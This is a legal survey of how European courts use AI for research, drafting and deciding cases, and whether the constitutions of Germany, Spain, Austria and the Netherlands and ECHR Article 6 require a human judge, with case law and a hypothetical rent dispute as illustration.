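# Automated and AI-Assisted Court Decisions in Europe: The Right to Reasons and the Right to a Human Judge

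## What courts automate and which rights apply

Automated and AI-assisted court decisions are judgments and orders that software helps to prepare, word or determine. European courts already use software to search case law, sort files and remove names from judgments before publication, and a few pilot projects produce draft judgments. Most of the law that limits this use predates the software. National constitutions, the European Convention on Human Rights and European Union law guarantee a hearing before a judge and a decision with reasons, but these guarantees were written with only human judges in mind.

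The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), an expert body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public catalogue of court software. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted 176 tools in the catalogue, 51 of them added in 2025. CEPEJ had received no reports of a decision-making process that runs without any human supervision. The legal questions therefore arise mainly where a judge and a machine both contribute to the result.

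### A judgment and three ways to use a machine

In a hypothetical rent dispute, a tenant owes €1,000 a month. After the heating fails, the tenant pays only €800 a month for three months, and the landlord sues for the unpaid €600.

The judge first makes findings of fact about how long the heating was out and whether the tenant told the landlord. The judge then identifies the relevant law, here a rule that lets tenants pay less while a flat has a serious defect. Two sensible judges may differ when applying that rule to these facts, because they have to decide how much a cold flat is worth. If this judge allows a reduction of 10 percent, the outcome is that the tenant owes €300. The reasons explain to both sides how the court got from the evidence to that figure and why it rejected the landlord's objections.

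Courts can use AI for research, drafting or deciding. In research use, an AI system finds, sorts or summarises material, and the judge then decides and writes alone. The system might turn the emails between landlord and tenant into a timeline and retrieve earlier judgments on broken heating. In drafting use, the judge first settles on 10 percent and enters the result, and the system then writes some or all of the reasons. In deciding use, the system proposes or sets the outcome. For example, it works through the file and proposes €300 to the judge. This remains deciding use even when she signs the decision, because the system produced the figure.

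The boundaries between these uses are not firm, because research can also change the result of a case. If the timeline omits the email in which the tenant reported the fault, a judge who trusts it may find that the tenant never gave notice. Drafting carries a different risk. A large language model, meaning an AI system trained on text that produces fluent answers and can invent sources, will write plausible reasons for almost any outcome. A judge sometimes discovers while writing her reasons that they do not hold, and she may miss this if she only reads finished ones. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

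### What courts use in 2026

Of the 51 tools new in 2025, CEPEJ classed 33 as decision support and 25 as information and assistance services, with many tools in two categories. "Decision support" covers much more than tools used to decide cases, including software that summarises texts, extracts details from applications or calculates compensation. The total may also overstate the number of separate systems, because some countries list the modules of one system separately. Countries have no systematic data on the tools' effects, and CEPEJ knows of no evidence that AI has made decisions more accurate or justice fairer.

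The most detailed picture comes from Germany, where the presidents of the highest regional courts and of the Federal Court of Justice published an inventory of projects in the civil and criminal courts in April 2026 (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Much of the inventory concerns dictation, translation and anonymisation. The tools that come closest to the judgment are mostly for mass claims, where thousands of people bring nearly the same case. For example, buyers of diesel cars have sued manufacturers over manipulated emissions, and air passengers sue for the fixed sums that EU law grants for long delays and cancellations. The passengers' cases depend on a few facts, such as how late the plane was and why.

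The German Judges' Association reported 53,150 air passenger claims in the first half of 2026 at the local courts for the 20 largest airport sites, according to *Weniger Fluggastklagen gegen Airlines* (2026). That was a fall of 20 percent, the first marked one since 2021, but it still leaves about 100,000 claims a year. The association wants more AI in the courts to cope with the load (Gaugele, *Verspätete Flüge*), but it also fears a wave of AI-generated lawsuits (Gaugele, *Richterbund warnt*). The federal government, however, told parliament that it has no reliable figures on AI-written filings, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*.

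The following projects from the presidents' inventory bear most directly on how judges decide and write.

| Project | Court | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLGA | Higher Regional Courts of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe | Support with diesel mass claims | In live operation |
| MAKI | Regional Courts of Hildesheim and Osnabrück; also Hamburg | Structures, summarises and compares the contents of files in mass claims | In testing |
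| Fluggastrechteverfahren II | Local Court of Erding, near Munich airport | Extracts data from the claim and produces a draft judgment | Pilot for selected types of case |
| FraUKe | Local Court of Frankfurt | Helps judges handle air-passenger cases and word the judgments | Finished; a demonstrator |
| FRIDA | Local Court of Frankfurt | Produces documents in traffic-offence cases by fixed rules | Pilot |
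| Legal Co-Pilot "Mietrecht" | Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia | Assistant for tenancy law | Test finished |
| GSJ | Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia | Language model adapted to the work of courts | In development |

Based on the inventory's description, MAKI is research use. The Erding pilot is harder to classify. If the judge chooses the outcome before receiving the draft, the pilot is drafting use. Otherwise the draft proposes an outcome, and the pilot is deciding use however freely the judge rewrites the text. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts urge caution with ready-worded proposals, since a proposal can anchor the decision of a judge who formally remains free.

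Not all court automation is AI. Family courts in most German states calculate maintenance with programs such as WinFam and FTCAM, which follow rules that people wrote. A judge can retrace every step from income to monthly payment, which is not possible with a language model. The presidents would therefore confine language models to preparatory work. Most of the German AI projects do not have their own model. According to the German answers in the *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), nearly all of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant legal documents and passes them to an existing language model along with the question.

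*Richter KI* (Müller, 2026) reports that a circle of lawyers in the CSU, a Bavarian party, wants to go further and have AI work through simple proceedings first, such as traffic offences. That would be a deciding use of AI, or close to one. It is a proposal, and no German court works this way.

The Dutch judiciary has taken nearly the opposite course. In December 2025 it introduced its own language model, RechtspraakGPT, but barred its use for judging. *AI en rechtspraak* (Beekhof and de Kluiver, 2026), by two lawyers on the staff of a Dutch district court, describes the rules. Any employee who has completed a compulsory course may use the system. Judges may not have it analyse the documents in a case, weigh evidence or draft a judgment, because it does not meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The two lawyers expect that meeting them will take at least another five years.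 They think judges may use it to summarise published case law or to produce blocks of plain-language text that concern no particular case. According to the Dutch answers to the CCJE, staff must also keep case documents and personal data out of the system because it runs in the cloud, and a filter rejects requests that relate to a judicial decision.

This leaves only limited use for research. But in its AI strategy, the judiciary expects AI to play a large role in analysing files and preparing draft judgments.

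Spain sits between the two. Its judges have a research system that classifies documents, links them to the legislation and case law they cite, summarises them and answers questions about them. For drafting, the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spanish judges, told the CCJE survey that it was analysing a pilot project for model decisions in certain kinds of mass litigation. In March 2026 the project was still a plan under study. Other Spanish tools handle administrative tasks. The filing platform LexNET, for instance, extracts names and other details from a submission and fills in the form that routes it to the right court.

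There is less evidence for Austria. The two Austrian respondents to the CCJE survey wrote that colleagues might be using AI to summarise facts, to research the law or, going beyond research, to prepare a legal conclusion in an individual case. The tools are private products, and the specialised ones cost more than many courts can afford. An internal guideline of the Justice Ministry forbids putting case data into services such as ChatGPT, but the respondents left open whether it can bind judges in their judicial work. Some regional administrative courts planned to use AI in decisions on legal aid. The respondents expected decisive steps in the civil and criminal courts during 2026.

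The Austrian answer shows that official inventories miss part of the practice. CEPEJ uses the term "shadow AI" for the unauthorised use of public AI services inside courts. Nobody has measured it in these four countries, but it has occurred. A Dutch judge in Gelderland used ChatGPT in a judgment of June 2024, well before the judiciary had its own model.

### Which rights, and which courts interpret them

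If a language model wrote the judgment in the rent dispute, the landlord could object on five grounds. The right to the lawful judge requires that general rules determine in advance which judge hears her case. The judicial monopoly reserves judicial power to judges, though some national constitutions establish this more plainly than others. The right to reasons requires the court to explain its decision and answer the arguments that matter to the outcome, such as her claim that nobody told her about the heating. The right to be heard allows her to comment on everything the court relies on, which could include material from a machine, and requires the court to consider what she submits. Equality of arms protects her from being at a substantial disadvantage to the tenant in presenting her case.

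She would begin with the national courts, and her route depends on the country. In Germany she could appeal where the law allows it, and then complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that the judgment violates her constitutional rights. In Spain she could bring a comparable complaint, the *amparo*, to the Constitutional Court. Austria's Constitutional Court reviews statutes and the judgments of administrative courts, but not a civil court's judgment in a rent case, for which the Supreme Court is the highest court. The Netherlands has no constitutional court.

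The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial before an independent and impartial tribunal in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights and obligations. The landlord could apply to the Court only after using the remedies in her own country. The Court would not overturn the judgment in her case, but it could find that the state had violated Article 6 and award her compensation.

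Article 6 has more weight in Austria and the Netherlands than a treaty usually has. In Austria the Convention has the rank of constitutional law, so the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that conflicts with Article 6. In Germany the Convention ranks only as an ordinary federal statute, although the Constitutional Court reads the constitution in its light. In the Netherlands, Article 120 of the Constitution forbids judges to test acts of parliament against the Constitution, but Article 94 obliges them to set aside statutes that conflict with treaty provisions binding on everyone. If the Dutch parliament allowed software to decide small claims, a judge could therefore refuse to apply the statute on the ground of Article 6 but not on constitutional grounds. The Constitution's articles on an impartial judge and on reasons are still relevant, and Beekhof and de Kluiver cite them alongside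 Article 6.

The third authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law. Usually a national court sends it a question and then decides the case using the answer. The fair-trial provision it applies is Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Unlike Article 6, Article 47 also covers disputes that Strasbourg does not treat as civil or criminal, such as asylum and ordinary tax cases, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. An air passenger who claims compensation under the EU regulation can rely on it. The landlord normally cannot, because rent reduction is a matter of national law. Luxembourg's rulings therefore apply to a large group of the mass claims that attract the most automation.

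### Few rulings on judges who use AI

The CCJE survey asked each country whether its supreme or constitutional court had ruled on the judiciary's use of AI. Germany answered no, and the Netherlands answered "not applicable". Austria cited only a decision about a lawyer's use of AI, in which the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint in a criminal matter that AI had apparently drafted without a proper check by the lawyer responsible. Spain reported Supreme Court pronouncements that touch on AI, but no doctrine on judges' use of it in reaching decisions.

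Most of the principles in this field therefore come from outside it. One source is the case law on human judges, such as rulings on how fully a court must answer a party's arguments. These rulings transfer fairly well because they set a standard for the judgment itself, and a judgment that ignores a party's main argument is defective whether a person or a machine wrote it. They help less with questions that never arose when humans wrote every judgment, such as whether a judge may sign reasons that no person composed.

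The other source is the case law on automated decisions outside the courts, by tax offices and other authorities or by private companies. These rulings deal directly with software. But when a court orders a tax office to reveal how a program arrived at an assessment, it does so partly so that the taxpayer can contest the assessment before a judge. A calculation in a judge's own ruling gets no such independent check, except on appeal where the law allows one. This difference may justify stricter duties for courts than for authorities, though a ruling about a tax office cannot settle whether it does.

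## Whether national constitutions reserve judging to people

The most basic objection to a court decision made by a language model is that no judge decided the case. The constitutions of Germany, Spain, Austria and the Netherlands all give judging to judges, and each contains provisions that make sense only if a judge is a human being. But none says explicitly that judges must be human, and no supreme or constitutional court in the four countries has held that software cannot be a judge. Lawyers have inferred the ban on machine judges from these texts, and German lawyers have worked it out in the most detail.

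### The German argument

Article 92 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". In a 2026 paper, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts derive two rules from this wording. First, judging is a public task, so companies that build court software must not interfere with its core. Second, only natural persons may judge. By judging, the presidents mean the decision itself, which the Constitutional Court described in 1957 as finding and pronouncing what is lawful. In the rent dispute, that is the ruling that the tenant owes €300. A program that only extracts the parties' names from the file does not conflict with Article 92.

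Biallaß (2023), in *Stellungnahme zum Einsatz von ChatGPT im Justizbereich*, an opinion by a local court judge for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, reads "the judges" in Article 92 as natural persons in light of Article 97(2). That paragraph protects judges from dismissal and lets the legislature set their retirement age, which would be pointless for a program. The German Judges Act also supports this reading, since it requires "social competence" of candidates, provides for appointment for life, and has judges swear to decide to the best of their knowledge and conscience. The law professor Johannisbauer (2023) points out in *Einsatz von ChatGPT im Justizbereich* that the procedural codes presuppose people too, since a chamber of an administrative court consists of three judges and two lay judges.

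The statutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Parliament could amend the Judges Act by a simple majority and an ordinary statute cannot determine what the constitution means. The Act does show that the legislature has always taken "judge" to mean a person.

Article 97(1) makes judges independent and subject only to the law. Lawyers usually invoke it against ministers who interfere in cases, but Biallaß applies it to judges themselves. She argues that independence exists to protect the parties, so a judge cannot waive it and can violate it by her own conduct. If the judge in the rent dispute adopts a proposed figure without being able to follow how the system reached it, she is no longer deciding under the law alone. The presidents similarly argue that nobody can take responsibility for a decision without sufficient insight into its basis. They consider rule-based programs probably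 harmless in this respect, though such programs cannot depart from the normal case they were written for.

The argument from Article 97 is strong against adopting an outcome that the judge cannot check, but much weaker against using a model at all. Nobody can trace how a language model works out that a fight took place at a park bench and not at a bank (the German word *Bank* means both), but a judge who reads the file can see for herself which it was. The presidents use this example to show that an opaque model need not make the judgment opaque. Biallaß notes that at least one author, Nink, seems not to share her view that an untraceable proposal takes away the judge's independence.

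Under Article 101, nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. Each German court adopts a plan in advance that allocates incoming cases, for example by the first letter of a party's name, so that neither a ministry nor a court president can pick the judge for a particular dispute. If software sets the outcome, the person designated by the plan has not decided the case. But a court could in theory write a program into its plan, so the argument against AI under Article 101 depends mostly on the judicial monopoly in Article 92. The presidents argue that the state breaches Article 101 when it lets anyone judge who does not meet the requirements of Article 92, and that a ruling by AI would be such a case.

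It also has a high threshold. According to Ahrens's summary of the case law in *Zugang zum Gericht*, the Federal Constitutional Court looks for an arbitrary or manifestly untenable application of the rules on jurisdiction, or a decision that fundamentally misjudges what Article 101 means. An ordinary mistake about who should hear a case is not enough. The constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia (VerfGH NRW) applied the same test in its *Beschluss vom 11. Februar 2020*, which concerned judges who rule on motions to remove themselves for bias. Courts developed this test for disputes over which human should have decided. It fits badly where the right judge signed a figure she had not examined, because the rules on jurisdiction were formally followed.

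Finally, Article 103 grants the right to be heard "in court". The presidents take this to mean a hearing before the judge who decides, and conclude that it rules out fully automated proceedings. Section 309 of the Code of Civil Procedure likewise allows only judges who attended the hearing to give the judgment. The presidents consider software that supports the decision compatible with Article 103, as long as the judge conducts the proceedings and alone makes the final decision.

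### How firm the German ban is

The best-known statement of the ban is a resolution from the May 2022 annual meeting of the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte), which declared that the Basic Law forbids a "decision robot". The presidents added that the Basic Law sets stricter traceability and transparency requirements for software that proposes decisions to judges. They criticised AI that would standardise sentencing, forecasts of reoffending or the weighing of evidence, but they welcomed the pilot projects and wanted suitable systems in use soon for diesel and air passenger claims.

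The resolution expresses the considered opinion of people who run courts. It does not bind judges or cite any article of the Basic Law, but the 2026 paper supplies the legal argument for it. Biallaß describes the legal literature as practically unanimous that AI cannot take a judge's place, and lists a working group of the federal states and the federal government's Data Ethics Commission as holding the same view. No German court has had to decide the question.

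EU law does not settle the matter either. As the presidents note, the EU AI Act does not list the "robojudge" among its prohibited practices. The Act's preamble calls for the final decision to remain a human activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself prohibit anything.

Biallaß records one dissent from the general view, by Huber and Giesecke in a 2020 handbook on AI and robotics. The text of the Basic Law leaves room for dissent, because Article 92 does not contain the word "human" and much of the evidence that it means humans comes from statutes that parliament can change. A dissenter could also argue from the purposes of the guarantees, since a program has no career at stake and a court could fix its version in advance, just as it fixes the allocation of cases.

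The trouble with this defence is that somebody has to choose, train and update the program. A justice ministry that did so would gain more influence over every rent judgment in the state than it ever had through promotions. The presidents also understand being bound by the law to include recognising exceptions, considering the social consequences of a decision and answering for the result, as well as applying rules consistently. A model may get better at recognising exceptions and considering consequences, but it cannot answer for the result as the Basic Law requires of a judge, through an oath, disciplinary proceedings and, in extreme cases, prosecution for perverting the course of justice.

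Bernzen, whom Biallaß also cites, raises the possibility that a constitutional amendment could lift the ban on machine judges. A two-thirds majority in both chambers can amend Articles 92 and 101, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 requires separate organs for legislation, administration and the courts. Parliament can therefore remove the ban if it rests on the word "judges" in Article 92, but not if human dignity requires a human judge.

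The presidents do argue from dignity, saying that the state must not degrade a person to a mere object or, following Nink, reduce anyone to the numerical logic of a machine. This argument is serious when a court sends a defendant to prison, but harder to make for a passenger claiming €250 for a late flight, who may care more about a quick answer than about who gives it. An amendment limited to small money claims, with a judge available on request, would therefore have a better chance of surviving than one that replaced judges generally.

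### Penalties, court officers and payment orders

Germany's Constitutional Court has never ruled on a machine judge, but it has twice dealt with people who decided in a judge's place. In 1967 (BVerfGE 22, 49), it examined the power of tax offices to impose criminal fines for tax offences, subject to court review if the taxpayer asked for it. It held that this violated Article 92 of the Basic Law because only judges may impose criminal penalties, even for lesser offences, and the chance to go to a judge afterwards does not make up for a first decision by an official.

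That holding concerned human officials, but it carries over to software quite easily. If a trained tax official may not impose a criminal fine, even one subject to review, it is hard to see how a program could. German practice is consistent with this even where the procedure is highly routine. For minor crimes, courts use the penal order, a written conviction without a hearing, which a judge must issue.

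The holding covers only criminal penalties, however, and parliament largely decides what counts as one. In 1968 it reclassified most traffic violations as administrative offences. An authority now imposes the fine, and a judge gets involved only if the driver objects. The Constitutional Court accepted this system, and the *Volume 29* index of its decisions lists an order of July 1969 that allowed even a driving ban as an additional consequence of such an offence. The CSU's lawyers have suggested that AI should begin with traffic offences. Article 92 would be a small obstacle to this if the software replaced the authority that imposes the fine, but a very large one if it replaced the judge who hears the objection.

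The second ruling, BVerfGE 101, 397 of January 2000, concerned the *Rechtspfleger*, a senior court officer who handles land registers, estates and similar business without being a judge. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtspflegergesetzes* (1998) describes how these officers had taken over whole areas of formerly judicial work and become an independent part of the courts. In this case, an officer had approved a transaction for an estate, and the statute then left those affected no way to contest the approval. The Constitutional Court held that a court officer is not a judge in the constitutional sense, and that the law must leave a way to have a judge review the officer's decision.

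Under the two rulings, a non-judge may decide first in matters such as estates if those affected can then turn to a judge, but may not impose criminal punishment even then. Neither ruling settles whether the non-judge may be a program. The officers in the 2000 case were trained people with independence under their governing statute, and Biallaß argues that this independence bars them, too, from using AI systems whose workings they cannot understand.

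German courts have nevertheless automated one kind of decision for decades. A creditor who wants money can apply for a payment order instead of suing. The law has allowed machine processing of these applications since the 1970s, and a machine-produced order needs a court seal but no signature. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The creditor fills in a form that names the debtor, the sum and the ground of the claim.
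2. The court's computer checks that the application is complete and formally admissible, and issues the order. Nobody examines whether the debt exists, and the order has to tell the debtor so.
3. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. After an objection, either side can have the dispute transferred to a trial court, where a judge hears it from the beginning.
4. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which has the same effect as a default judgment. The debtor then has two more weeks to contest it.

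If the debtor does not respond within either period, the creditor can have a bailiff enforce the claim even though no judge has looked at it. Court officers are responsible for the procedure, and a bill before the Bundestag provided for the states to transfer such work to lower-ranking registry clerks.

Lawyers can give two reasons why the automated payment order does not violate the judicial monopoly. The first is that a debtor who wants a judge can get one by objecting. On that reasoning, parliament could create a similar procedure for air passenger claims, in which software would assess the delay and its cause, and a judge would hear only the cases in which someone objected. The second is that the software does no judging, because it only records that a creditor has made a claim and that nobody has disputed it. If that is the reason, the payment order is no precedent for software that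 assesses whether a storm excused the airline.

The second account fits better with the Constitutional Court's 1957 definition of judging as finding what is lawful. The 1967 ruling also counts against relying on the objection alone, at least for penalties. But the court has not had to choose between the two accounts for civil claims, and a German parliament that wanted automated small claims would rely on the first.

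### Spain, Austria and the Netherlands

The other three constitutions contain the same basic elements, in different strengths.

| Country | Who may judge | Which judge | Signs that a judge is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | "The judges" (Art. 92) | The lawful judge (Art. 101) | Protection from dismissal, retirement age (Art. 97) |
| Spain | Judges and magistrates; only the courts may judge and enforce judgments (Art. 117) | The ordinary judge whom the law determines in advance (Art. 24) | Judges are irremovable and personally liable (Art. 117) |
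| Austria | Judges; trained court staff for certain listed kinds of business (Arts. 87 and 87a) | The lawful judge, with cases allocated in advance (Arts. 83(2) and 87(3)) | Retirement age (Art. 88) |
| Netherlands | The judiciary, for civil disputes and criminal offences (Arts. 112 and 113) | The court that the law assigns, unless the person agrees otherwise (Art. 17) | Appointment for life (Art. 117) |

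Spain's constitution has the most emphatic wording. Article 117(3) gives the power to judge *exclusively* to the courts, and Article 117(1) describes their judges as independent, irremovable, liable and subject only to the law. In judgment 47/1983, the leading case on the predetermined judge, the Constitutional Court held that the law must create the court and give it jurisdiction before the events in dispute, and that the guarantee extends to the court's composition. A program that a ministry introduced for pending cases would fail that test on timing alone, but an objection to one that parliament established well in advance would have to rest on Article 117.

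The closest Spanish ruling on Article 117 resembles the German one of 2000. In judgment 58/2016, the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that kept some decisions by court clerks (*letrados*), trained lawyers who run much of the procedure, from any review by a judge. As in the German case, the court held that people must have access to a judge, and the conclusion that a machine cannot be that judge is an inference.

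Spain also shows that having a judge available is sometimes not enough. Clerks issue Spanish payment orders, and in *Finanmadrid* (2016) the EU Court of Justice considered an order against consumers who had not responded. No judge had checked their loan contract for unfair terms, and Spanish law did not let the judge in charge of enforcement do so later. The Court held that EU consumer law does not allow this. Debtors who do not respond may not know that their contract contains an unfair term. Any system in which software decides first and a judge reviews the decision only if someone objects would have the same problem with consumers.

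Austria offers the strongest analogy. The Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) decision *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2015/3/3 G181/2014 ua* (2015) concerned a Vienna statute that let court officers decide appeals against administrative fines where the maximum fine was €1,500 or less. The responsible judge could give the officers instructions and take over any file, and a party who disagreed with the outcome could have the judge decide the case again. The court still struck the provision down because it found such appeals by their nature unsuitable for court officers.

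The Vienna Administrative Court itself had brought the challenge, in seven traffic cases. It argued that establishing the facts and assessing them legally is the core of a judge's work, and it complained that the officers' basic course had lasted 13 days. The Vienna government replied that the legislature may choose which tasks to delegate, and that court officers already handled 81 percent of all matters in Austria's district courts. The ruling limits what the legislature may delegate, even where a judge supervises and can reopen everything.

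Austria's constitution does not mention software, but it leaves little room to argue that automated fines are allowed. It permits delegation only to "specially trained" non-judicial employees, under Article 87a in the ordinary courts and Article 135a in the administrative courts. Since a program is not an employee, on a plain reading Austria would have to amend its constitution before a program could take over even the simple business that court officers now handle on their own. No court has held this, though the inference takes fewer steps than in Germany.

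The Austrian right to the lawful judge in Article 83(2), by contrast, guarantees that the competent body decides, in its proper composition, but does not by itself require that body to be a human judge. Austrian courts apply the right to administrative authorities as well as to judges. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 1994/6/27 93/16/0060* (1994), for instance, cites settled case law that a wrongly composed panel of an authority violates it. Article 83(2) would therefore help the landlord if a panel of three had left the decision to one member and a chatbot.

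The Dutch constitution gives judges a weaker monopoly. Article 113 gives the trial of criminal offences to the judiciary, but since 2008 prosecutors have been able to impose fines and community service by penalty order. The accused can object and have a court try the case. The German court rejected a similar arrangement in 1967. Only imprisonment is reserved to the judiciary without exception. Article 116 allows outsiders to take part in judging, but its wording refers to "persons", and under Article 117 the government appoints judges for life. These provisions imply that judges are people as clearly as those in the other constitutions do.

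If a statute put software in a judge's place, however, a Dutch court could not rely on that assumption against it, only on Article 6. If a court used software without any statute, ordinary procedural law would give more help. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that when a decision rests partly on an oral hearing, the judges who held the hearing should in principle also make the decision, so that what the parties said there is taken into account. The case was about replacing one judge with another, but the same reason applies at least as strongly to replacing a judge with software that was not at the hearing.

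### Where drafting use falls

All of these arguments concern the decision, which stays with the judge when AI is used only for drafting. Biallaß therefore thinks the Basic Law does not forbid judges to enter their reasons as keywords and have a language model turn them into prose. She still regards writing as genuinely judicial work, and she doubts that judges would save much time if they checked the text properly. She thinks a complete proposal with outcome and reasons is probably unlawful. Rollberg, whom she cites for the opposite view, trusts judges to resist the convenience of such a proposal and make their own final check.

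Johannisbauer treated the same question as purely academic in 2023 because ChatGPT's answers to legal problems were too often wrong. That reason no longer holds, now that a German court is piloting software that drafts judgments, and it was never a constitutional one. Whether Article 92 reserves judging to people does not depend on how good the machine is. If the article does not reserve judging to people, poor quality is a reason to wait.

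The presidents speak of a "grey zone" between help with formalities and the ruling itself. They place writing the judgment, along with scheduling, taking evidence and holding the hearing, in the core of judicial work that Article 97 protects. Article 97 forbids avoidable outside influence on the judge, so it mainly restricts the court administration. A ministry may not order judges to use a drafting tool. Nor may it pressure them indirectly, by calculating staff numbers or appraising judges on the assumption that they use the tool, or by making them justify every departure from its suggestions. The presidents let a judge who freely chooses such a tool adopt its proposal if she has examined it, questioned its assumptions and reached her own conviction.

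In an intermediate case, the judge in the rent dispute settles on 10 percent by feel, enters only the number, and lets the system find the grounds. She has made the ruling, so the judicial monopoly as the Constitutional Court defined it in 1957 seems intact. Article 97 is the bigger problem because it binds her to the law. If she cannot say which rule and which facts led to 10 percent, it is doubtful that she applied the law. This is an inference from the German texts, and no court in the four countries has tested it.

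A Spanish royal decree-law of 2023 allows algorithms to draft all or part of a judicial decision, but the draft is not a decision until the competent authority validates it. The decree-law does not specify how closely a judge must read the draft before validating it.

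## Whether the European Convention requires a human judge

Article 6 guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" but does not say that the tribunal must consist of people. No ruling of the European Court of Human Rights on an AI judge is known as of December 2026, and Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, also writes that European courts have not yet faced such a judge. The Court has dealt with software only in peripheral parts of a trial, such as filing. In a 2022 French case cited in the Council of Europe's guidance on AI in the justice system, it found a violation because the courts insisted on electronic filing although the platform had stopped a party from filing. Whether Article 6 requires a human judge therefore has to be determined from its wording and from cases about human judges.

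### The wording of Article 6

The Court interpreted these words most fully in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland*, a December 2020 judgment by the Grand Chamber, its largest bench (text available on the legal database lagen.nu). Iceland was setting up a court of appeal with 15 judges. An expert committee chose the 15 best candidates, but the minister of justice replaced four of them without giving adequate reasons. Parliament then approved the whole list in one vote, although the law required a vote on each candidate. One of the minister's four choices later sat on the bench that upheld a man's conviction for traffic offences. The Court held unanimously that Iceland had violated his right to a tribunal established by law.

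The Court defines a tribunal first by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence on the basis of legal rules, after proceedings that follow a prescribed course. Software could perform that function. The body need not be a court in the ordinary sense, since in *Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984) the Court accepted a prison's board of visitors as a tribunal. But the definition also refers to the terms of office of the tribunal's members, and in *Ástráðsson* the Court added that a tribunal by its very nature consists of judges selected on merit, meaning technical competence and moral integrity.

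A state could test a program's competence more thoroughly than it tests any human candidate's. Moral integrity is harder to assess. A program does not take bribes, but only because it cannot be tempted, and it is unclear whether that counts as integrity. The Court had no reason to consider this, because the Icelandic case concerned political interference in appointments and nobody disputed that the judges were qualified. The Court's language shows that it thinks of judges as people, but it did not hold that they must be.

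"Established by law" means that parliament, rather than the government, regulates the courts, and that each bench follows the rules on its composition. A court that let software decide cases without a statute authorising it would very probably fail this requirement. Iceland had argued that a flawed appointment should matter only if it made an unqualified or ineligible person a judge. The Court rejected this test as too narrow, but a program would fail even Iceland's test under the present laws of the four countries.

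If parliament passed a statute, this phrase would help the landlord in the rent dispute much less, because the Convention does not prescribe a particular constitutional model. However, the Court accepts that an appointment that complies with national law can still violate Article 6 if its result defeats the purpose of the guarantee, which is to protect the courts from undue interference. A statute that let a ministry exchange one language model for another at will would risk violating Article 6 in this way.

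The Court describes independence as both a "state of mind", in which the judge withstands outside pressure as a matter of moral integrity, and a set of institutional safeguards against undue influence. Legislators and engineers could build the safeguards for a machine, but the "state of mind" requirement, read literally, can be met only by a judge that has a mind.

Impartiality also has two parts. The Court asks whether the judge is personally biased and whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. The second test suits software quite well. If an association of landlords had paid to train the model, for example, the tenant could object without proving that the model had treated him wrongly.

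### Arguments for an implied right

Farooqui argues that the drafters of 1950 took human judges for granted and so had no reason to write the requirement down. Other parts of the Convention are consistent with this. Article 5(3) requires that an arrested person be brought promptly before "a judge or other officer", and the Court held in *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979) that this officer must personally hear the detainee. Article 21 requires the Court's own judges to be of high moral character. There is little doubt, then, that the drafters pictured human judges, but this doesn't show whether they would have required them had they considered the question. The Court also does not treat the drafters' expectations as binding.

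The argument from human dignity does not depend on what the Convention's drafters had in mind. In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) use dignity as a principle for interpreting the whole Convention, and they say it includes protection from dehumanisation. They argue that a judicial AI could dehumanise people by not hearing them, or by denying them human judgement and empathy. They conclude that Article 6, read this way, "strongly suggests the need to preserve human judges" at the core of the process. Farooqui says they find an existing right to a human judge in Article 6, but their own wording does not go that far.

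The Court's case law gives this argument from dignity some support. The Convention's original text does not mention dignity, but in *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002) the Court called respect for human dignity and freedom the very essence of the Convention. However, it has developed the idea mainly in cases on ill-treatment and private life, and much less in cases on fair trials. Many people also never meet their judge today. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) the Court accepted that an administrative court could dismiss a taxpayer's appeal against a tax surcharge without an oral hearing. If a judge who only reads the file respects a taxpayer's dignity, the argument has to depend on a human being having thought about the case rather than on a personal meeting.

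There is some psychological evidence that this matters to people. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, summarises studies in which people accepted decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when they thought the procedure was fair. They wanted a chance to put their case ("voice"), neutrality, respectful treatment and an authority that was trying to be fair. She argues that AI can damage all of these in ways that human judging does not, so it is wrong to treat biased judges and biased machines as the same problem. However, the classic studies compared human procedures with each other, and attitudes to machines may change. The Court also asks whether a party's doubts about a tribunal are objectively justified, so a feeling of unfairness is not enough.

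Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, connects being heard to a court's duty under Article 6 to properly examine the parties' submissions and evidence, which he treats as separate from the duty to give reasons. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, the Court objected that the national courts had made no effort to analyse one of the applicant's allegations. Górski doubts that AI can do such an analysis in a complicated case, because the evidence does not follow a predetermined pattern. He also doubts that AI can follow changes in social attitudes, for example when a court has to decide how much exaggeration is acceptable in public criticism. He would accept automation for simple matters such as undisputed invoices.

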